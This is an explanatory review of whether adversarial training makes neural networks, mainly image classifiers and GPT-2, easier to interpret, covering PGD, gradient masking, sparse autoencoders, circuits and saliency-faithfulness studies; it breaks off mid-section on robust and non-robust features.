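# Does adversarial robustness make language model internals easier to interpret?

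## What robustness, gradients and interpretability mean here

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its answers. The link between the two comes from image recognition, where Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that classifiers trained for robustness have gradients people can make sense of. Some researchers likewise expect that training a language model to resist attacks would make its internals easier to understand.

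### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, someone adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

Researchers define "slightly" by fixing a set of allowed perturbations. The largest change the set permits is the perturbation radius, ε (epsilon). Under the most common rule for images, the ℓ∞ rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 rule, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. A typical ℓ∞ radius for small colour images is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. A claim of robustness holds only for the chosen set of perturbations. Training against ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection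 against other kinds, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Adversarial training does the same on the worst perturbations an attack can find within the allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem. For n training examples it reads:

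$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, and δᵢ is a perturbation from the allowed set 𝒮. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the δᵢ that makes the loss as high as possible for each input. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss low.

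Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step computes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result lies outside the allowed set, PGD replaces it with the nearest point inside. The attack often starts from a random point and runs for a chosen number of steps.

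Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. This suggests that PGD comes close to the worst case any gradient-based attack could find, though a rare worse point could still exist. "Robust" in this literature usually means more robust than a standard model, and a robust model can still misclassify many images under attack. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack.

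A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a token embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. An attacker can swap whole tokens or perturb the embeddings directly. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) perturbs the embeddings of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Each embedding may move by 5 to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the training run. Other methods perturb activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

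### Input gradients and how they mislead

PGD uses the input gradient, the derivative of a model's output or loss with respect to its input. For an image, the gradient has one number for every pixel and colour channel, so it can be displayed as an image. A large value marks a place where a tiny change would alter the output a lot.

Researchers often treat these values as attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. This assumes that sensitivity to a tiny change reflects contribution to the output, but the two can differ. A saliency map displays attribution scores over the input. A gradient is perceptually aligned if it looks to people like features of the class it points towards, such as ears and whiskers for "cat".

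In a language model, the derivative is with respect to the token embeddings. Each embedding in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, so the gradient also has 768 numbers per token, none of which corresponds to anything a person can see. Researchers usually collapse them into one score per token, for instance by taking the length of the gradient vector or its dot product with the embedding. They then display the scores by shading some words in the sentence darker than others.

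Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because a model's gradients have become useless to gradient-based attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a case in which a classifier's final probabilities become so extreme that numerical error turns the loss and its gradient into zeros. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples may be as close to the original input as before.

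Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, relied on masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They found no sign of masking in adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it. Six years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* still ranked masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and then breaks.

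Gradient masking has several warning signs. A one-step attack may beat a many-step attack, random search may find adversarial examples that the gradient misses, or an attack with no size limit may fail on some inputs when it should always succeed. Elimadi uses a related check, accepting a model only if its losses under one-step and ten-step attacks differ by at most 0.10 nats, the unit of loss. Four of six adversarially trained candidates passed. A small gap cannot rule out masking by itself, because gradients useless to both attacks would also produce one. But the ten-step attack raised the loss of all six candidates, so their gradients were of some use to it.

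Gradient masking matters for interpretability because the attack and the saliency map use the same gradient. Comparing the saliency maps of a standard model and a masked one shows nothing about the effect of robustness.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel that runs through the whole model. The token embeddings enter the stream first, and each component then takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP blocks transform the content of each position separately. Because the outputs add up in one place, a component in an early layer can affect any component in a later one.

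At each position the stream is a long list of numbers, and individual numbers don't necessarily mean anything. Researchers instead look for features, which Anthropic (2025) describes as interpretable building blocks of the model's computations. A feature is typically a direction in the space of activations. For example, one feature might represent that the text is in French.

A model may benefit from representing more features than it has dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines superposition as representing n features in fewer than n dimensions. Two neurons can represent two features at right angles, with no overlap. If they represent five, the directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates some of the others. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that this interference does little harm while few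 features are active at once, because the network can suppress small overlaps. But it makes inspecting neurons one at a time harder, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector x, rewrites it as a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds an approximation x′ from that list:

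$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in a learned dictionary, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction to add. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activation, which pushes most entries of z to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Elimadi uses a variant that fixes the average number of active features directly. Its dictionary has 12,288 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, with about 32 active on each token. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE representations of concepts are fragile, and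 doubted that they are fit for monitoring models without further processing.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. A popular test case is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version with the names swapped. They copy one component's activation from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. A common score for a circuit is the share of the model's normal performance that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the corrupted run. The components can be attention heads, MLP blocks, SAE features or single neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using neurons.

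A circuit with a good score may still explain little. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, knocking out a task's own circuit hurt accuracy about as much as knocking out another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but the neurons varied so much between examples that few recurred across the task.

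### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers call a model interpretable when explanations of it are plausible, when they are faithful, or when the model is easy to reverse-engineer. An explanation is plausible if people find it reasonable, so asking people is a fair test of plausibility. For example, a saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph labelled "dog" is plausible.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, regardless of how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement cannot settle this, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A test has to act on the model instead, for example by erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. They also expect no explanation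 to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation is an approximation, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes or no.

A model is easy to reverse-engineer if a person can work out how it produces a behaviour from a small number of parts. Elimadi measures the difficulty as the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour at a chosen level of faithfulness. Circuit size is an imperfect proxy for human effort, because a circuit with fifty connections can be harder to understand than one with a hundred.

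Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case in which explanations differ in plausibility but none is faithful. A system explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the words convincing and the punctuation odd, so they learn when to trust the model and perform better.

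Robust training could similarly improve one aspect of interpretability without improving another. A film-review classifier's saliency map might start highlighting words like "dreadful" instead of commas, while the circuit that produces the classification stays as large and complex as before. Even two measures of the model's internals can disagree. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 used fewer SAE features on a task than the standard model did, but its circuit was not uniformly smaller.

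### Where the question came from

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts that began in February 2023, Stephen Casper argued for a general link between robustness and interpretability that runs in both directions. Casper was then a PhD student at MIT working on adversaries and interpretability (Filan, 2023). Networks trained to have cleaner saliency maps tend to be harder to fool, he argued, and adversarially trained networks tend to have clearer attributions and internal features that are easier to visualise.

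Casper's preferred explanation is that standard networks rely on non-robust features. These patterns help predict the right label, but a tiny perturbation can flip them and they mean nothing to a person. If the fragile features are mostly the same as the unreadable ones, removing one kind also removes the other. He also considered another explanation, that robustness and interpretability are both side effects of regularisation, the general practice of constraining a network during training. He thought the correlation alone could not decide between the two explanations, but other experiments led him to favour the first, which he claimed only for vision.

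The forum post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* lists reasons to train adversarially, one of which is to stop a model from relying on a poor heuristic, such as classifying images by high-frequency noise. A commenter suggested that such training might also help interpretability, because the features that remain afterwards tend to give clearer visualisations. The commenter drew every example from vision networks and wondered whether language models would behave the same way.

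Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations. Leonard Bereska's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposed using it to study the question by training standard and robust models on the same benchmark tasks, extracting the circuits of each, and comparing their structure. It also proposed testing whether networks with more superposition are easier to attack.

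Bereska expected difficulties because circuit methods scaled poorly to large models and some convincing analyses had turned out to be illusions. Networks can also reorganise and keep a capability after researchers remove the circuit that seemed to provide it, so the first circuit found may be one of several that can provide that capability. Bereska and colleagues published a test of the superposition idea on image classifiers in December 2025, and Elimadi's September 2026 study makes the circuit comparison in a language model.

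## What experiments on image models found

Most of the evidence that robustness helps interpretability comes from image classifiers, and most of it concerns input gradients. In the early experiments, researchers looked at the gradients and judged whether they resembled anything recognizable. Later researchers tested whether the gradients mark the pixels a model uses, and asked people to rate the resulting saliency maps.

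### Gradients that look like objects

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gave weak early evidence that robustness makes networks easier to interpret. Penalising networks for having large input gradients made them fairly robust and their gradients easier to read. Adversarially trained networks, included for comparison, seemed only slightly more readable than ordinary ones.

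A year later, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues reported a much larger difference. They trained standard and robust networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. For each test image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displayed it as a picture, only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed the edges and outlines of the object.

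They then followed the gradients much further than in training, increasing the ℓ2 radius on Restricted ImageNet from 1 to 40. With a standard network, PGD mostly added noise to the original photograph, while with a robust network it added features of another class, and the result could often pass for a member of that class. This is also evidence against gradient masking, since useless gradients would not lead from one class to another.

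All of this is evidence of plausibility. Tsipras and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the pictures and called the experiments exploratory. They did not test whether bright pixels in a gradient mattered more to the prediction than dark ones.

Robustness cost accuracy on unperturbed images, and the cost grew with the perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ rule, they report these accuracies:

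| Radius | Standard network, clean images | Standard network, under attack | Robust network, clean images | Robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, rather than on perturbed images alone, reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 8/255, it raised that accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.6%. On MNIST, robust training lowered accuracy on clean images by only about two percentage points at the largest ℓ∞ radius. When training images were scarce, robust training sometimes raised accuracy, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

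Tsipras and colleagues also proved that some tasks force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p = 0.95. Each of d other features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, for instance 3/√d. Each of these weak features is almost useless alone, but their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so when η = 3/√d its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

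An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η moves the mean of that average from ηy to −ηy. A classifier that relies on the average is then almost always wrong. More generally, any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

A classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean inputs is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack. One that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the task itself makes accuracy on clean inputs conflict with accuracy under attack.

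In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 standard ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. In their fitted curve, each halving of the error rate reduces the size of the ℓ∞ perturbation needed for an attack by the same amount.

In a small experiment, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one used only a small number of strongly correlated pixels. A linear classifier's weights are also the gradient of its score, and they are nearly the whole model, so robust training made the model itself simpler along with its gradient. In a deep network, a clean gradient doesn't guarantee a simpler model.

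### Features inside the network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activations in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these activations, which they call the representation R(x) of an image x. They trained robust versions of the network at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on both Restricted ImageNet and the full ImageNet.

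Their inversion experiment starts with a source image x₁ and a target image x₂. Gradient descent then changes the source until its representation matches that of the target:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

In a standard network, a very small change to a source image can make its final-layer representation almost identical to that of a target image that looks nothing like it. In a robust network, changing the source to match the target's representation also makes it look like the target. This happened even when the source was random noise and when the target came from a class the network had never seen.

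The effect of robust training extended well beyond the small changes that the training objective forces the network to ignore. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how much the source image could change. A small change was enough to bring the standard network's representation close to the target. The robust network's representation stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the training radius.

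Researchers also visualised individual components of the representation by using gradient ascent to change an image until one component was as active as possible. With standard networks the result usually looks meaningless, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, which makes it hard to know how much of a picture comes from the network rather than the constraints. With robust networks, plain gradient ascent produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes. A component gave the same pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that pattern. Stopping the ascent early added stripes to a photograph without destroying the rest of it.

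These results mainly concern plausibility, because people judged by eye what each picture showed. They also matter for reverse-engineering, since tracing a computation requires knowing what its parts respond to. The synthetic pictures agreed with the test photographs, which makes it less likely that the patterns are an artefact of the method. Engstrom and colleagues did not trace how earlier layers build the features or determine how many features the network needs for a decision.

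Robust training lowered accuracy more on the harder task. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.4% on the nine broad classes of Restricted ImageNet, and from 76.1% to 57.9% on the full ImageNet, where the robust network classified only 35.2% of images correctly under attack.

More recent work applied the idea to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and larger models such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images, use this encoder. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong et al. (2025) continued training the encoder on perturbed images, without using labels. An attack searches for a perturbation that moves the image's vector as far as possible, with a penalty for large perturbations, and training then moves the vector back toward its original value.

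After fine-tuning, the saliency maps looked more sensible, and the number of concept detectors in the encoder (units that respond to one concept people can name) rose from 42 to 159. Counting these units is more systematic than judging pictures one at a time, although the count depends on which concepts researchers look for. Finding them is only the beginning of reverse-engineering the encoder. Gong et al. also argue theoretically that the fine-tuning pushes the encoder to represent its input sparsely.

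The improvements carried over to other datasets and to vision-language models built on the encoder. Those models also process text, but the reported gain in interpretability is in how they process images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some loss of accuracy on clean data as inevitable when vision-language models become robust.

### Robustness without adversarial training

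Readable gradients might come from adversarial training in particular and have little to do with robustness in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\nu)\big]$$

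Here f is an ordinary network, called the base network, and ν is random noise with standard deviation σ. Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a guarantee. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged class scores, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can change the predicted class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. In practice nobody can compute the average exactly, so researchers estimate it from random samples and the guarantee holds with high probability.

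Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs but never on adversarial examples. They then repeated the gradient experiment, altering photographs with 300 PGD steps towards a chosen class within an ℓ2 distance of 40. The photographs took on recognisable features of that class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network again produced noise. When they synthesised whole images, the results resembled the right class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

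This supports a link with robustness in general, but some of the improvement from smoothing could come from averaging gradients rather than from robustness. The gradient of a smoothed classifier is an average of gradients at noisy copies of the image, and SmoothGrad, a popular way to clean up the saliency maps of ordinary networks, takes the same kind of average. Kaur and colleagues usually averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step, and using a single copy made the images only a little less developed. This weakens the case for averaging as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, because 300 successive steps with fresh noise also average out some of the noise.

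This evidence is again about how plausible the images look, which the authors judged by eye. A larger σ makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate. The most convincing images came from the least accurate setting, σ = 1, where the attack tended to produce one coherent object. At σ = 0.25, it scattered parts of the object around the image.

### Whether gradients mark the pixels a model uses

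A saliency map can look right and still misrepresent the model. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, gave the example of guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient to produce sharp pictures. Other researchers had shown that this method partly reconstructs the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues therefore tested directly how faithfully saliency maps describe the model.

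The researchers ranked the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by the network's gradient and tested the ranking in two ways. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy, which should drop a lot if the ranking is good. Keep and Retrain (KAR) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking should leave accuracy almost intact. Both tests train a new network because the original might fail just from never having seen images with blanked-out pixels. The researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three networks at each level, and compared the results with those from a random ranking.

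The gradients did better on these tests as the perturbation radius used in training increased, except on the KAR score for plain gradients of networks trained under the ℓ2 rule. Multiplying each gradient value by its pixel value gave better scores than using the gradient alone.

Retraining can also distort the scores. If the blanked pixels trace the outline of a ship, a new network can learn to recognise ships from the shape of the hole, which would make ROAR scores look worse and KAR scores look better. Under ℓ∞ training both scores improved as the radius grew, so this effect cannot explain the whole trend.

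Kim and colleagues also found that the scores fell almost steadily as accuracy on clean images rose, again except for plain gradients under ℓ2 training and KAR. They call this a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But changing the training radius changed both, so the result does not show that lower accuracy by itself makes gradients more faithful. At similar accuracy, ℓ2 training was better for finding important pixels, and ℓ∞ training was better for ruling out unimportant ones. The networks were small, and the standard one reached only 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the exact trade-off may not be the same in stronger models.

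Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, devised a stricter comparison, called DiffROAR. It asks whether pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

The first term is the accuracy of a new network trained on images that keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients. The second is the same for the k% with the smallest gradients. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the ranking is worse than random.

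For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever the images kept fewer than 40% of their pixels. This means that the pixels a saliency map would rank as most important were poorer guides to the class than those it would rank as least important. Simpler standard networks did somewhat better. A network trained on pictures of clothing gave a ranking about as good as a random one, and a network trained on photographs of house numbers scored above zero.

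Robust networks scored clearly better on all four datasets, and a larger training radius improved their scores further. On the house numbers, with 10% of pixels kept, they beat the standard network by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. These results come from ranking pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. When Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, neither standard nor robust networks passed the test.

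DiffROAR relies on the assumption that a network retrained on partly blank images learns the same features as the original. To avoid this assumption, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where they knew which pixels mattered. Each image consists of two squares, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines that carries no information about it. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom square.

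Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of these images correctly. Blanking the pattern of lines changed almost none of their predictions, so both kinds of network relied on the digit. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the lines, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

In a variant where the digit was always on top, the standard networks' gradients also marked only the digit. This suggests that a standard network's gradient on one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect that Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They proved that this leakage can occur in an idealised network of unlimited width.

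The leaked gradient is correct as a derivative, since drawing part of a digit in the other square might well change the output. But when it is read as an attribution, it appears to show that the network used the pattern of lines.

BlockMNIST provides the clearest evidence that robust training can improve faithfulness, because the result does not depend on anyone's judgment of how good a map looks. But its images are much simpler than photographs. Robust training also did not reduce accuracy on BlockMNIST, while on the four real datasets the robust networks were less accurate on clean images.

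### Stability and human ratings

Researchers also want explanations to be stable, meaning that similar inputs get similar saliency maps. Shah and colleagues point out that stability differs from faithfulness. A method that returns the same map for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. If a model behaves erratically across similar inputs, a faithful explanation must vary erratically too.

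Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on the same networks. They used Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The comparison covered 1,000 test images per dataset that all the networks classified correctly. Using plain gradients as saliency maps, they found these changes from the standard to the adversarially trained network:

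| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The sparsity score is the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same attribution and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all of it. Robust training concentrated the attribution maps on fewer pixels, strongly on the first two datasets and barely on ImageNette. The ImageNette network was also the least robust, with 12.2% accuracy under attack.

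The maps became more stable to changes in the input. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the prediction unchanged, the robust networks' maps kept more of their structure on all three datasets. But the maps became less stable relative to changes in the output. For this they used a measure called relative output stability:

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ c\big)}$$

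Here φ(x) is the saliency map and z(x) is the list of logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The maximum runs over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means the map can change a lot while the logits hardly change. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust training makes the maps sparser but less stable by this measure.

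Part of this trade-off may come from the formula. Robust training tends to make logits change less when the input changes, which shrinks the denominator and raises the score even if the map is no less steady than before. The numerator divides each pixel's change by its original attribution, so tiny changes can produce very large values in a sparse map, where many attributions are close to zero. The finding is compatible with the better input stability and does not necessarily mean that the maps would look unstable to a viewer.

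Bhusal and colleagues treated the instability as a real defect and tried to repair it. They began with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)w. For two inputs x and x′, the gradients φ differ by at most

$$\lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sup_z |H''(z)|\ \lVert w\rVert^2\ \lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply H curves, so a model with less curvature has steadier gradients. The bound covers only one layer, but it motivated adding a block near the start of a deep network that slightly blurs the activations. Combined with adversarial training, the block improved output stability on all three datasets and kept nearly all the sparsity. Accuracy stayed about the same on the two smaller datasets but fell from 70.8% to 66.6% on ImageNette.

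Their faithfulness results are weaker than those of Shah and colleagues. They used a test called ROAD, which fills in the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measures how quickly the original network's performance drops. Robust training made almost no difference for plain gradients. It helped more with integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion MNIST. The effect of robustness on faithfulness therefore depends on the test and the attribution method.

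Finally, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images, ten each from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students saw a map from each kind of network without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Network | Enough information | Trust |
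|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarially trained with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students compared the maps side by side, 58% chose the blurred version as the easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained one and 15% the standard one. They often called the standard maps too noisy and described those from plain adversarial training as sharper but incomplete.

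These ratings are better evidence of plausibility than researchers' own impressions, because the students did not know which network had produced each map. But the average was near 3 on a five-point scale, which is only neutral. The students were also not asked to predict what a network would do or spot its mistakes, so the ratings do not show that they understood the robust networks better. They trusted the robust networks' classifications more, even though those networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images from the same two datasets.

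## Theories of why robust image models have meaningful gradients

Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust image models form recognisable pictures. This needs an explanation because adversarial training doesn't directly optimise for readable gradients. Some theories explain why a gradient would look meaningful to people, and others explain why it would describe the model accurately.

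### Distance to the boundary in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, began with a linear classifier. It computes a score f(x) = w·x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of the score is w for every input, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs that score zero. The shortest route from x to the boundary runs along w, and each unit of distance changes the score by ‖w‖. The distance to the boundary is therefore

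$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the input and the gradient. This distance is also the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that can change the prediction. For an input of a given length, more robustness means a gradient closer to the direction of the input (or its exact opposite), so the gradient looks more like the image.

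The two-pixel image x = (4, 3) has length 5. A linear classifier with weights (1, −1) gives it a score of 1, and the decision boundary is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening the first pixel by 0.5 and brightening the second by 0.5. The angle between the gradient and the image is 82°. With weights (1, 1), the score is 7, the boundary is 4.95 away, and the angle is only 8°.

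The link no longer holds if the score includes a constant, f(x) = w·x + b. With weights (1, −1) and b = 6, the image is again 4.95 from the boundary, but the angle between the gradient and the image is still 82°.

Deep networks contain many such constants, called biases. For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues split each class score exactly into x·∇f(x) and a remainder that comes from the biases. Without biases, the linear result carries over, but using the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's score and its closest rival's. The formula gives the distance to the boundary only if the network is roughly linear between the image and the boundary.

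They tested the idea on networks made robust to varying degrees by a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The median alignment between image and gradient rose with median robustness on both MNIST and ImageNet, although on MNIST it eventually levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, the images furthest from the boundary also had the best-aligned gradients, but no correlation was visible within a single ImageNet network. For photographs, the theory therefore describes an average trend across networks and does not predict which images will have readable gradients.

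Alignment is also a poor measure of interpretability. A gradient that copied a whole photograph of a dog on a lawn would be perfectly aligned with it, but would not separate the dog from the lawn. Alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded, for example whether black is 0 or −1.

A related argument explains why saliency maps become sparse. Under the ℓ∞ rule, an attacker can move every pixel by ε in the worst direction, which changes the score by about

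$$\varepsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1$$

Training against this attack therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values, which tends to push many of them to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and an objective closely related to adversarial training, in a limit where the data and the network grow while ε shrinks. The result helps explain the sparser maps that Bhusal and colleagues measured, but it does not predict that the remaining bright pixels will outline the object in the image. The same reasoning does not favor sparse gradients under the ℓ2 rule, although networks robust in that sense also have readable gradients.

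### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the explanation in the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

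$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

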